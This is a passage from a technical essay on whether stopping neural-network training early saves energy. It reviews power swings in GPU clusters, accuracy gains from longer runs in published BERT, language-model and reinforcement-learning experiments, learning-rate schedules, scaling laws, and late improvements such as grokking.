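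Choosing a batch size only to finish training quickly can waste energy. Huber and colleagues trained ResNet50 for 100 epochs on different numbers of GPUs, with each GPU processing 256 images per step. The error rate stayed near 28% up to 32 GPUs, a total batch of 8,192, and reached 42% at 256 GPUs, a total batch of 65,536. The 256-GPU run was by far the shortest, but it used about 15% more GPU energy than the single-GPU run.

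### Power swings

The GPUs in a large training job alternate in lockstep between computing and exchanging results. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia report in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025) that a GPU can draw close to its rated maximum power while computing and close to its idle power while exchanging results.

With tens of thousands of GPUs, the whole site's power rises and falls together. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 megawatts while computing and drop to 7 megawatts within milliseconds when it starts communicating. A fast gas turbine can change its output by perhaps 10 to 20 megawatts a minute. Repeated swings can also match the natural frequencies of generators and power lines and damage equipment.

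Premise 1 survives such swings because it needs only a steady average. Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*, model the load as a square wave that jumps between a high level and a low one. If D is the share of each cycle spent at the high level, then

average power = D × high power + (1 − D) × low power

Suppose the 50,000-GPU job computes for 90% of each cycle. Its average power is 0.9 × 35 + 0.1 × 7 = 32.2 megawatts. As long as the two power levels and D stay the same, every full cycle uses the same energy, and a day of training uses about 773,000 kWh. The largest dips in the production trace that Jensen and colleagues used were about 22 seconds apart. A 22-second cycle uses about 200 kWh, so stopping partway through one would change the day's total by less than 0.03%.

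The one-minute averages that McDonald and colleagues plotted would hide any swing much shorter than a minute. But the average drifts if D changes, for example because the network slows down or the developers start saving copies more often.

Some methods of smoothing power swings use energy without training the model. Firefly, a program built by Choukse and colleagues, runs unneeded matrix multiplications on a GPU whenever its activity drops. It can hold the chip at its rated power and slows training by less than 5%. Ardestani and colleagues preferred a version that runs all the time but yields when it detects that the training job needs the chip. It removed the swings from training on Meta's cluster and slowed the job by less than 3%, but it can draw up to about 800 watts per GPU on its own.

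In the 50,000-GPU example, filling every dip to 35 megawatts would raise average power from 32.2 to 35 megawatts, so the job would use about 9% more energy for the same number of training steps. Dummy computation also removes the energy savings that the FourCastNet runs got during communication, because waiting GPUs no longer draw less power.

Batteries avoid most of this waste by charging during the dips and discharging when the GPUs speed up. Jensen and colleagues built a 10-kilowatt prototype that combines a battery with an electrical filter and sits between a rack and the rest of the data centre. On a recorded power trace from two old GPUs, it used 19% less energy than dummy computation did. That figure probably overstates the saving on a long run, because the test was short and the dummy program needed a 41-second warm-up. In the researchers' more cautious example, avoiding 5% waste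 at a 30-megawatt cluster would save over $1.3 million a year, or about 13 million kWh at the electricity price they use.

Another option is to start jobs a few seconds apart so that their power swings partly cancel. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes this for sites that run several jobs at once. The method needs no dummy work or extra energy storage, but it helps little when one job fills the site.

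If smoothing runs throughout training, energy still rises in proportion to time, but at a higher rate. If operators switch it on halfway through, later steps use more energy than earlier ones.

### The conditions for a straight line

Suppose developers stop a run early and skip the last share x of its time. Then

share of energy saved = x × (average power in the skipped part ÷ average power in the whole run)

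Stopping a run early saves the same percentage of energy as time only if average power is the same in the skipped part as in the rest of the run. If GPUs drew 1,200 watts for the first nine tenths of a run and 1,000 watts for the last tenth, skipping that last tenth would save 10% of the time but only about 8.5% of the energy.

In practice, the two powers are close to equal when all of the following conditions hold. Comparing two separate runs of different lengths also requires these conditions to match between the runs.

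- The number and type of chips stay the same.
- Power caps and clock settings stay the same.
- Every step does the same work, with the same network, batch size and input length.
- The GPUs spend the same share of their time computing, communicating, waiting for data, testing the model and saving copies.
- Any dummy computation runs throughout or not at all.
- The skipped part lasts much longer than one power swing, so minutes at least.
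- Start-up and other one-off work use little energy compared with the whole run.
- If the figure covers the building, its overhead for cooling and power conversion stays the same.

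## What doubling the training has bought in measured cases

Premise 2 of the 2022 argument is that the last part of a long run improves a model only slightly. A handful of published experiments change the length of a run and little else, and their results vary more than the premise suggests. Several doublings of training length produced no measurable gain, others produced gains of less than a point, and one nearly doubled a model's score on maths problems.

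Let A(N) be the accuracy that a training recipe reaches after N steps, averaged over many runs that start from different random values. Lengthening the run from N₁ to N₂ steps then gives

marginal gain = A(N₂) − A(N₁)

energy per point = added energy ÷ marginal gain

Researchers report accuracy gains either in percentage points or as relative improvements, and the two are easy to confuse. A model that goes from 83.7% to 84.4% accuracy has gained 0.7 percentage points, which is a 0.8% improvement relative to its starting score. It also makes 4.3% fewer mistakes, because its error rate fell from 16.3% to 15.6%. "Point" alone means a percentage point.

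The definition uses an average because two runs of the same recipe rarely score the same. If repeats of the shorter run differ by a whole point, a half-point gain from a longer run may be luck.

### Repeating the BERT experiment

Devlin and colleagues took copies of BERT-Base from different points in pretraining, fine-tuned each one on MNLI and plotted accuracy against the number of steps. Fine-tuning took at most an hour on one of Google's TPU machines, so the four days of pretraining used nearly all the energy needed for the gain of almost 1 point. They did not estimate how much the curve would vary between pretraining runs.

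Sellam and colleagues at Google pretrained it again 25 times, for 2 million steps each. They used the same recipe for every run but varied the starting parameters and the order of the training text. For five of the runs they also kept copies from earlier in training, so they could compare the same models at 1 million and 2 million steps. They fine-tuned each copy five times per task.

| Task | 1 million steps | 2 million steps | Difference in points | p-value |
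|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.7% | 84.4% | +0.7 | below 0.001 |
| RTE | 64.4% | 65.5% | +1.1 | 0.141 |
| MRPC | 86.1% | 86.0% | −0.1 | 0.564 |

RTE is an inference task like MNLI, but with about 2,500 training examples instead of 392,000. In MRPC, the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing. Only the MNLI gain is well established, because its p-value is low, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce such a gain. The difference on RTE is larger but could easily be due to chance.

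Even the 0.7-point gain may overstate the benefit of doubling the training. The 1-million-step copies appear to come from the middle of runs planned for 2 million steps, so they are probably unfinished models, as BERT's halfway copy may have been.

In the same study, Sellam and colleagues could not match the original BERT on every task at once. After 1 million steps, their models lagged behind it on GLUE, the collection of language tasks that includes these three. They caught up only after 2 million steps, by which time they had processed roughly six times as many tokens as the original because they used long passages from the start. Differences in training text, settings and chance had lowered their accuracy by about as much as the second million steps raised it.

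### Why one copy of each is not enough

A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting parameters. Sellam and colleagues found that two BERT models from different pretraining seeds gave the same answer on 90.1% of MNLI examples, compared with 93.6% for two fine-tunings of the same pretrained model. The models differed far more on HANS, a test of sentence pairs on which common shortcuts for MNLI fail, where accuracy varied by nearly 20 points across pretraining seeds. Anyone who compared one short run with one long run could therefore mistake a lucky seed for the effect of longer training.

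The limited number of test questions adds a second source of luck. To handle both, Sellam and colleagues devised a test that they call the Multi-Bootstrap. It estimates how much a result would change if someone repeated the whole experiment, by drawing new samples from the data already in hand:

1. Draw five runs at random from the five available, allowing repeats, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
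2. Draw a new set of test examples in the same way, as large as the original set.
3. Calculate the average accuracy of the chosen runs on the chosen examples, at 1 million steps and at 2 million, and subtract.
4. Do this 1,000 times.

The p-value is the share of the 1,000 differences that are negative. None were negative on MNLI, 141 were negative on RTE, and 564 were negative on MRPC.

Each subtraction in the test uses the same runs and examples for both scores, so a lucky run or an easy set of questions raises both and largely cancels out. On MNLI, the scores at 1 million and 2 million steps overlapped heavily, but the longer-trained copy scored higher almost every time.

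Resampling only the runs or only the examples makes results seem more certain than they are. In a separate comparison of two ways to reduce gender bias in BERT, the p-value was 0.132 when the researchers resampled both, 0.005 when they resampled only the runs, and 0.053 when they resampled only the examples. The step comparison is limited because its five runs can represent only part of the variation among all possible runs.

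For newer language models, the noise between training runs depends mostly on what researchers measure, and averages over many tests are steady. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports repeating the last 10% of a 1.6-billion-parameter model's pretraining three times with different text. Scores on single tests varied by up to 1.7 points, but the average over ten tests had a standard deviation, a measure of typical spread, of 0.1 points. The three runs shared their first 90%, so fully separate runs would probably differ more. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers fifty full pretraining runs of small models, with ten random seeds at each of five sizes. Most of the runs developed similarly, with a few outliers.

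Scores on single tests are much less steady. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, moved by 2 to 3 points between consecutive saved copies. The paper therefore compares whole training curves to measure how many fewer tokens one model needs to reach another's accuracy. If two runs use the same energy per token, the share of tokens saved is also the share of energy saved.

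Fine-tuning and testing also add noise. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing only the fine-tuning seed moved scores about twice as much as the 3.4 points of sampling error expected from a 1,000-question benchmark. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance of 18.22 across five seeds on a version of RTE, or a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. With that much variation, a gain of 1.1 points on RTE is hard to detect. The noise is worst on very small tests. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), scores on 30 competition maths problems, each worth about 3 points, varied by up to 15 points when only the testing seed changed.

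### The energy price of a point

In the earlier example of 8 GPUs, doubling the steps of a 240 kWh run adds another 240 kWh. If the doubling buys 0.7 points, as it did on MNLI, then

240 kWh ÷ 0.7 points ≈ 340 kWh per point

The energy per point on MNLI is very sensitive to the size of the gain. It would be 240 kWh for a gain of 1 point and 800 kWh for a gain of 0.3 points. The RTE gain may well be zero, so although the same arithmetic gives about 220 kWh per point there, that figure doesn't show that the extra training was more efficient than on MNLI. When a gain is within the noise, the energy per point is undefined, and the result should be reported as 240 kWh of extra training with no detectable improvement.

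The 240 kWh run is hypothetical, but the chip-hours for the MNLI gain come from real training runs. Sellam and colleagues' two-million-step runs each took about 1,728 TPU-hours, so the second million steps took about 864. Those steps raised MNLI accuracy by 0.7 points, so each point took roughly 1,200 TPU-hours.

Measuring how much energy an accuracy gain takes can use more energy than the longer training itself. In the example, five paired runs of double length would use 5 × 480 = 2,400 kWh, ten times the 240 kWh that a single doubling adds. Separate, finished runs at the shorter length would need another 1,200 kWh. This may be why so many comparisons of training length use one run per setting.

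### Half and a quarter of the training

The energy needed to gain a point also depends on how far into training a developer measures it. Samuel, Kutuzov and colleagues (2023), in *Trained on 100 million words and still in shape*, trained an improved BERT-style model on the British National Corpus, a curated collection of about 100 million words. Their standard run processed as many tokens as they estimated the original BERT had processed. They also trained the model for twice, half and a quarter as many steps. The energy figures in the table assume that the standard run uses 240 kWh, as in the example.

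| Extension | MNLI accuracy | Gain in points | Added energy (kWh) | kWh per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter to half | 83.8% → 84.4% | 0.6 | 60 | 100 |
| Half to standard | 84.4% → 85.1% | 0.7 | 120 | 170 |
| Standard to double | 85.1% → 85.2% | 0.1 | 240 | Undefined (gain within noise) |

Each score has a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 points over five evaluation runs. The first two doublings of training raised the score by almost the same amount, but each doubling takes twice as much energy as the one before, so the energy used per point gained rose. The third doubling barely raised the score.

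Samuel and colleagues concluded that half the standard number of steps gave comparable results and that a quarter was too few. Their average score over four GLUE tasks was 87.5% with a quarter of the steps, 88.5% with half, 88.2% with the standard number and 88.6% with double. But on MNLI alone, halving the steps lost 0.7 points, the same amount that Sellam and colleagues found to be a real gain from doubling.

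The small corpus may partly explain the early plateau. A standard run went through the same text about 1,000 times, compared with about 40 times for the original BERT. Further steps on new text might have improved the model more.

In *EarlyBERT*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2021) removed the less useful parts of BERT early in training and trained the smaller network that remained. To test whether the smaller network also needed fewer steps, they shortened pretraining for both it and the full network, then compared each one's performance with that of its own full-length run.

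| Version | 80% of full steps | 60% of full steps | 40% of full steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | −1.94% | −2.48% | −3.62% |
| Pruned BERT | +1.96% | −1.42% | −3.43% |

These are relative changes averaged over eight tasks with different scoring systems, so they aren't points of accuracy. One task, CoLA, uses a correlation score, and the full plain BERT got 0.45 on it. A fall to 0.41 would be a relative loss of 9%, which alone would lower the eight-task average by about 1.1%.

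Taken at face value, the plain BERT row contradicts premise 2, because the last fifth of the steps added 1.94% and the fifth before it only 0.54%. But the pruned network did almost 2% better with fewer steps, then worse again with fewer still. Chen and colleagues saw this as evidence that pruned networks can train for less time. Random variation of about 2% would explain it equally well, and if that is the cause, we can learn little about the shape of the curve from differences of 1% or 2% in either row. The drop of more than 3% at 40% of the steps is harder to attribute to chance, since it appears in both the plain and pruned networks.

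### Newer language models

Giving every run its own complete schedule avoids the unfinished-model problem. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained models of 0.5, 1 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 10 to 320 billion tokens, shrinking the parameter updates fully by the end of each run. They then tested the models on six sets of multiple-choice questions.

The 1-billion-parameter model averaged about 46% after 20 billion tokens and 52% after 80 billion. Going from 80 to 160 billion added less than a point. The first extension took about 10 billion tokens per point and the second more than 80 billion. If energy per token stayed the same, the energy needed per point rose at least eightfold.

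To see how this affected harder tasks, Qi and colleagues trained the models further on mathematical text and then fine-tuned them on maths problems. The share of test problems each model solved depended heavily on its size.

| Model | 80 billion tokens of pretraining | 160 billion tokens | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 12.1% | 12.8% | 0.7 |
| 4 billion parameters | 11.3% | 22.0% | 10.7 |

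A larger model takes more computation per token, so doubling the 4-billion-parameter model's pretraining used perhaps four times as much extra energy as doubling the smaller one's. It still used only about a quarter as much energy per point gained. The comparison favors the larger model somewhat, because it scored below the smaller one at 80 billion tokens. Even so, its gain of 10.7 points is much larger than the noise researchers usually report for averaged maths scores, and this is the clearest case here where following premise 2 would have wrongly ruled out a doubling. Qi and colleagues found that gains flattened at around 80 to 160 tokens per parameter. At 80 billion tokens, the small model was already in that range, while the large one had been trained on only 20 tokens per parameter.

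Longer pretraining can also make a model worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took copies of OLMo-1B, an open language model, saved at different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each one to follow instructions. The copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens then did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, although it had been the better model before fine-tuning and had used about 30% more pretraining energy.

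Springer and colleagues traced the loss to growing sensitivity, meaning that the longer a model had trained, the more it forgot when later training changed its parameters by a given amount. The OLMo copies came from one run and stopped at different points in its schedule, which could distort the comparison. The researchers therefore also trained much smaller models with complete schedules, and they found the same effect. They did not find the effect in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models, at least up to 3 trillion tokens of training.

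Continued pretraining, in which a finished model trains further on specialised text, follows a similar curve. Qi and colleagues trained their 1-billion-parameter model on between 2 and 42 billion tokens of mathematical text. After fine-tuning, it solved about 5% of maths problems with 2 billion tokens and about 12% with 32 billion, after which the score levelled off. Its general language scores fell as the mathematical text increased, unless the researchers mixed in some of the original general text.

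### Longer reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning takes up a growing part of training. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already been through 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and continued with the same method on 64 H100s.

| Extra steps | Extra hours | Maths score | Code score | Logic puzzles (Reasoning Gym) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
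| 0 | 0 | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 225 | 56.3 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| 535 | 133.8 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |

The first 225 steps brought small gains in maths, puzzles and code. The next 310 steps took about 5,000 more GPU-hours and raised the code score by about half a point, but the maths score fell by 0.06 points and the puzzle score by 0.65. Liu and colleagues describe these drops as stagnation and decline. The maths drop is too small to mean anything, and with one run per setting the puzzle drop could also be chance.

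*RLVE* (2025) reports the GPU time for continuing to train the same model, probably in the first extension in the table. The extension used 3,600 H100 GPU-hours and gained an average of 0.49 points over six reasoning benchmarks, or about 7,300 GPU-hours per point. The reinforcement-learning stages of Olmo 3 Instruct, in the earlier table of slopes, used an estimated 0.79 kWh per GPU-hour for the whole data centre. At that rate, the extension would have used about 2,800 kWh, or 5,800 kWh per point. The true figure could be quite different because the two projects set up their GPUs differently. The plateau was also partly due to the training tasks, since switching to new ones gained 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU-hours.

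A longer run can also raise one measure of ability while lowering another. Qi and colleagues varied reinforcement learning from 1 to 32 passes over the same problems. Accuracy on a single attempt peaked at around 8 to 16 passes, but the share of problems the model could solve in at least one of 16 attempts fell sharply after 4 passes. The extra training made the model more reliable on some problems it could already solve but left it unable to solve others.

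In the largest of these experiments, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted a curve that levels off to the scores from the first 50,000 GPU-hours and used it to predict the rest. The measured scores followed the prediction closely. So with a stable training recipe, a developer can estimate how much the second half of a run will improve scores before running it.

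### Small models and narrow tests

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than current commercial ones. BERT-Base has 110 million parameters, and the largest models in Qi and colleagues' comparison have 4 billion. The effect of longer training clearly depends on model size. The same doubling of pretraining barely helped their smaller model but greatly improved the larger one, and overtraining hurt OLMo at 1 billion parameters but not at 7 billion. A developer of a much larger model therefore can't use the tables above to determine how much it would gain from further training.

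The BERT results also rely heavily on one benchmark, and judging sentence pairs is a small part of what people use language models for. Samuel and colleagues tested the models they fine-tuned on MNLI on a second benchmark, HANS. Going from a quarter of the standard steps to the full number raised accuracy by 1.3 points on MNLI and by 5.8 on HANS, from 58.6% to 64.4%. The final doubling added 0.1 points on MNLI and 0.9 on HANS, but the HANS scores varied by more than a point between evaluation runs, so the HANS gain may be chance.

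## Why each further gain costs more

As a single network trains for longer, its accuracy rises quickly at first and then slowly. Accuracy follows a similar curve across different networks that need more and more computation, and the two curves are easy to confuse. Premise 2 is about a single network that trains for longer, but the most striking figures come from comparisons across networks, so they don't show how much energy a longer run needs.

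### Inside one run

Progress slows partly because a network learns some patterns much faster than others. *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics* (2021) uses this difference to explain how test error changes over a run. Suppose two patterns each account for 10 points of a network's error, and training halves the error from one every epoch and the error from the other every ten epochs. The first epoch removes 5.7 points of error. The sixth removes only 0.6, because the network has almost finished learning the fast pattern. Both epochs use the same energy, so removing a point of error takes about nine times as much energy in the sixth epoch as in the first.

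Cueto-Mendoza and Kelleher (2024), in *A framework for measuring the training efficiency of a neural architecture*, followed this decline with measurements of energy. They trained LeNet, a classic small image classifier, and a Bayesian version of it, which learns a range of likely values for each parameter instead of a single value. Each design came in five widths. The networks trained for 50 epochs on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. At each epoch the researchers calculated

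efficiency = current accuracy ÷ total energy used so far

Efficiency fell as training went on for every network on both datasets. It fell more steeply on MNIST, which is easy enough for accuracy to level off early.

This is weaker evidence for premise 2 than it looks, because the ratio is an average over the whole run and is a poor measure of the gain from the latest epoch. Before training uses any energy, a network that guesses at random gets about 10% of ten-category images right. Suppose each unit of energy then added 5 points. Accuracy would be 15% after one unit and 30% after four, so the ratio would halve from 15 points per unit to 7.5 even though the gain per unit stayed the same.

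In another experiment, which comes closer to measuring the marginal gain, they stopped training on MNIST as soon as a network got 99% of its training images right. The widest LeNet reached that point in 4 epochs and recognised 97.5% of the test digits. After 50 epochs, the same design recognised 99.4% and had used nearly seven times as much energy, so about 85% of the energy in the 50-epoch run went to the last 1.9 points. This estimate is rough, because energy per epoch differed by a factor of almost two between the experiments, but the share is still larger than the half that Gadepally described to MIT News. The same 1.9 points cut the network's mistakes from 25 per thousand digits to 6.

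Cueto-Mendoza and Kelleher then doubled the runs to 100 epochs. On MNIST, LeNet's accuracy did not improve meaningfully. On CIFAR-10, LeNet gained 2 to 4 points, depending on its width, and the Bayesian networks gained 5 points or more. The researchers still classed the LeNet runs on CIFAR-10 as overtrained, because the gap between training and test accuracy had grown by about as much as test accuracy had risen, or more. A widening gap suggests that a network is memorising its examples. But users only benefit from accuracy on new images, which was still rising, so the improvement on CIFAR-10 counts as a real gain for premise 2.

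### Why a finished run is hard to extend

The shape of the curve also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters. A rate large enough for fast early progress is usually too large for a network to settle precisely near a minimum of the loss, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains. Developers therefore lower the rate during the run according to a schedule. A common one follows half a cosine wave. Leaving out the short warm-up at the start, and assuming that the rate ends at zero,

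learning rate at step t = ½ × starting rate × (1 + cos(π × t ÷ T))

where T is the planned number of steps. Because T appears in the formula, the planned length affects every step. At step 500,000 of a run planned for 1 million steps, the rate is half its starting value. At the same step of a run planned for 2 million, it is still 85%. A copy saved halfway through the shorter run is therefore not equivalent to a copy from the longer one, as *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) points out.

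*Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) reports that, for language models, the best model at each training length tested was the one whose cosine schedule ended there. Models on longer schedules did worse at that point because their learning rate was still high.

A developer who extends a finished run can keep the learning rate at its low final value, but the model then makes little further progress. Raising the rate again makes the loss jump and recover only slowly. Either way, the extended run does worse than one planned for the full length, according to *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025).

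Learning-rate schedules also complicate the advice to skip the last part of a run. Loss falls faster when the learning rate drops, so the model can improve unusually quickly near the end of a scheduled run. A developer who stops such a run at 80% loses that improvement. To save a fifth of the energy while losing little accuracy, the developer has to plan a shorter run and fit the full schedule into it.

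Comparing finished runs of several lengths takes a lot of training. Portes, Blalock and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Benchmarking of Accuracy vs. Training Time with Cyclic Learning Rates*, trained ResNet-50 separately for 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 epochs, or 1,008 epochs in total, and repeated the set with three seeds. They then got nearly the same curve of accuracy against training time from a single 512-epoch run. The learning rate in that run fell and jumped back up over cycles that doubled in length, and they recorded the accuracy at the end of each cycle. The results differed from those of the separate runs by less than 0.1 points on average. With some added training techniques, the difference grew to almost 0.5 points, as large as many of the gains researchers want to measure.

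Many language-model developers now avoid fixing the length of a training run in advance. They hold the learning rate constant for most of the run, then lower it in a short final cooldown. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this schedule, warmup-stable-decay, the emerging standard for pretraining. Warmup-stable-decay matches the results of the cosine schedule when the cooldown is long enough. In the 2024 experiments, a model with 1 billion parameters averaged 46.2 across benchmarks when the cooldown took up 20% of the run, and 46.3 with a cosine schedule. *IMU-1* (2026) reports the same training loss for both schedules with a 20% cooldown, and a loss 3.5% higher with a 10% cooldown.

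With this schedule, a developer can save a copy of the model before the cooldown and continue from it later. Suppose the last 20% of the 240 kWh run in the earlier examples was the cooldown. To double the run's length, the developer goes back to the copy saved at 80% and trains for another 1.2 times the original number of steps, including a new cooldown. This uses 288 kWh, because the 48 kWh used for the old cooldown doesn't count toward the longer run. Under a cosine schedule, the developer would have to start again, which would use 480 kWh. The earlier figure of 240 kWh for a doubling therefore applies only if the developer chooses the longer run from the start.

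### Accuracy across different networks

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, studied the other curve. They gathered published results on ImageNet, a benchmark in which a network sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. For 51 models, they compared the error rate with the number of operations that the network needs to process one image. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the best straight line had a slope of −0.11. Because 1 ÷ 0.11 is about 9, this means

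computation ∝ (1 ÷ error rate)⁹

The 95% confidence interval for the exponent runs from 7 to 13.9. Thompson and colleagues describe the relationship as computation growing with performance raised to the ninth power. Their supplement defines performance as 1 divided by the error rate, so halving the error doubles performance.

With performance defined as 1 ÷ error, going from 80% to 81% accuracy takes the error from 20% to 19% and needs (20 ÷ 19)⁹, or about 1.6 times the computation. If performance meant accuracy, the same step would need (81 ÷ 80)⁹, or about 1.12 times the computation. The table gives the multiples for the central estimate and both ends of the interval.

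| Change in error rate | Exponent 7 | Exponent 9 | Exponent 13.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 19% | 1.4 times | 1.6 times | 2.0 times |
| 10% to 9% | 2.1 times | 2.6 times | 4.3 times |
| 20% to 10% | 128 times | 512 times | about 15,000 times |

Gaining a percentage point of accuracy takes more computation when the error rate is low, because it means removing a larger share of the remaining mistakes. One point is a twentieth of the mistakes at 20% error and a tenth at 10%.

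Some of this growth follows from statistics. Thompson and colleagues argue that estimation error falls at best with the square root of the amount of data, so halving it takes four times as many examples. If the network has to grow along with its data, training computation grows with the square of the number of examples, so halving the error takes 16 times the computation, a fourth-power law. The published results follow a much steeper ninth-power law, and Thompson and colleagues take the difference as a sign that large improvements in efficiency may be possible.

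The fit is loose, with computation explaining 43% of the variation in error between the models. A different formula, in which each one-point cut in error multiplies computation by about 1.5, explains 36%. When Thompson and colleagues added the year of publication to the analysis, they estimated that three years of better algorithms were worth a tenfold increase in computing power.

The total computing capacity a project used (number of chips × speed × time) is a more relevant measure for training energy. Only 13 of the ImageNet models had enough published detail to calculate it, and the exponent for those models was about 14. At that rate, going from 10% to 9% error needs about 4.4 times the computing capacity, though 13 models are too few for a precise figure.

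The models in the sample differ in design, size and year of publication, so these multiples don't measure the extra energy needed to extend a run. Moving from 10% to 9% error along the fitted line means replacing a network with a different one that does about 2.6 times as much computation on every image. The new network would use more energy in each training step and each time someone used it. A longer run trains the same network, so it adds nothing to the energy of each use.

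*Green AI* (Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) gives a well-known example of diminishing returns that also compares two designs. ResNeXt, an image classifier, needs almost 35% more operations to process an image than the older ResNet and is 0.5 percentage points more accurate on ImageNet. The pair fits the ninth-power line quite well, since on that line 35% more computation would lower a network's error from 20% to about 19.3%. But the comparison doesn't show what training ResNet for 35% longer would achieve. The paper's formula for the cost of an AI result leaves out the number of epochs, a simplification that Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge.

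### What doubling the data does to a language model's loss

Scaling laws for language models include both model size and training length, so they can separate a larger network from a longer run. The usual form comes from a 2022 study known by the name of its model, Chinchilla:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and its training data were. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training data. Researchers estimate the constants A, B, α and β by training many models. The Chinchilla estimates used more than 400, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

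In pretraining, most text appears about once, so a longer run means a larger D, which shrinks only the third term. *Predict before you train* (2026) gives the Chinchilla value of β as 0.28, so doubling the data cuts that term by about 18% (2^−0.28 ≈ 0.82). *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) uses exponents of about 0.35, and at that value a doubling cuts the term by about 22%.

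Suppose the third term is 0.300 after a run that used 240 kWh, and β is 0.28. The rest of the loss stays the same, and energy rises in proportion to tokens.

| Total energy | Third term | Loss removed | Added energy | Energy per 0.01 of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 to 480 kWh | 0.300 to 0.247 | 0.053 | 240 kWh | 45 kWh |
| 480 to 960 kWh | 0.247 to 0.203 | 0.044 | 480 kWh | 110 kWh |
| 960 to 1,920 kWh | 0.203 to 0.168 | 0.036 | 960 kWh | 270 kWh |

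At β = 0.28, each doubling of the training data uses twice as much energy as the one before and removes 82% as much loss, so the energy per unit of loss removed rises by a factor of 2 ÷ 0.82, or about 2.4. At β = 0.35 the factor is about 2.5. This is the strongest general reason to expect premise 2 to hold. The gains shrink steadily but never reach zero. Halving the third term takes about 12 times as much data at β = 0.28 and about 7 times as much at β = 0.35.

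The second term helps explain why the same doubling did so much more for the larger model in Qi and colleagues' experiments. After 80 tokens per parameter, a small model has little data-related loss left, and most of its remaining loss above E is due to its size, so more training cannot remove it. The formula predicts loss rather than scores on individual tasks, and a modest fall in loss can accompany a large change on one task, as when the larger model's score on maths problems nearly doubled.

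Researchers don't know the formula's constants precisely. *Predict before you train* applies the same formula to a model of particle collisions and finds a β of only 0.059, so doubling the data cuts the third term by 4%. In the same fit, any value of E from 0 to about 0.2 matched the data almost equally well. With E this uncertain, a developer can't tell how much of the remaining loss training could ever remove.

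*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula matches the runs used to estimate it, but that its errors grow as it is extended to runs that need more computation. It therefore predicts the next doubling more accurately than a run a hundred times as long. Changing a model's design can also shift the whole curve, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) fits a separate power law to each family of models.

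### Plateaus that ended in a late improvement

In some experiments, a network stopped improving for a long time and then improved sharply. The best-known case is grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples but does badly on new ones until much later in training. Researchers first saw it in small networks learning modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock. The networks memorised the examples in hundreds of steps but took thousands to get new ones right. Stopping at the plateau would have saved most of the training energy but left the networks with almost none of their eventual accuracy on new examples.

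Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, produced grokking on two other tasks. One was SCAN, in which a network turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The other was tracking how deeply brackets are nested, with only 50 training examples. On SCAN, networks generalised after about 1,700 steps at the highest learning rate and about 115,000 at the lowest.

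In *double descent* over epochs, test error falls, rises and then falls again. *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020) shows this for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels replaced by random ones. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) reports the pattern in runs of 4,000 epochs, but only for networks above a certain width. In narrower networks, test error did not fall a second time.

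Differences in learning speed may also explain this. *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks* (2024) describes test error as a sum of overlapping curves, some for features the network learns quickly and others for features it learns slowly. Each curve can fall and then rise as the network starts to fit noise. If the error from the fast features starts rising before the error from the slow ones starts falling, the total error rises in the meantime.

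Epochwise double descent does not always make a longer run worthwhile. Stephenson (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, found that the effect needs a minimum amount of noise in the data, and that stopping early is still effective above a second, higher noise level. Stephenson also removed the effect by changing how the network trained. The modified networks did as well as or better than those with standard training, so at least some of the long plateau came from a poor training method.

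Both effects come mostly from small experiments. Xu used a strong penalty on large parameters, known as weight decay, because grokking would otherwise have taken too long to appear. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) notes that grokking was first found on algorithmic tasks and that researchers have since induced it on other data. Commercial pretraining, by contrast, uses varied text, and the model sees most of it about once, so there is no fixed set of examples to memorise first.

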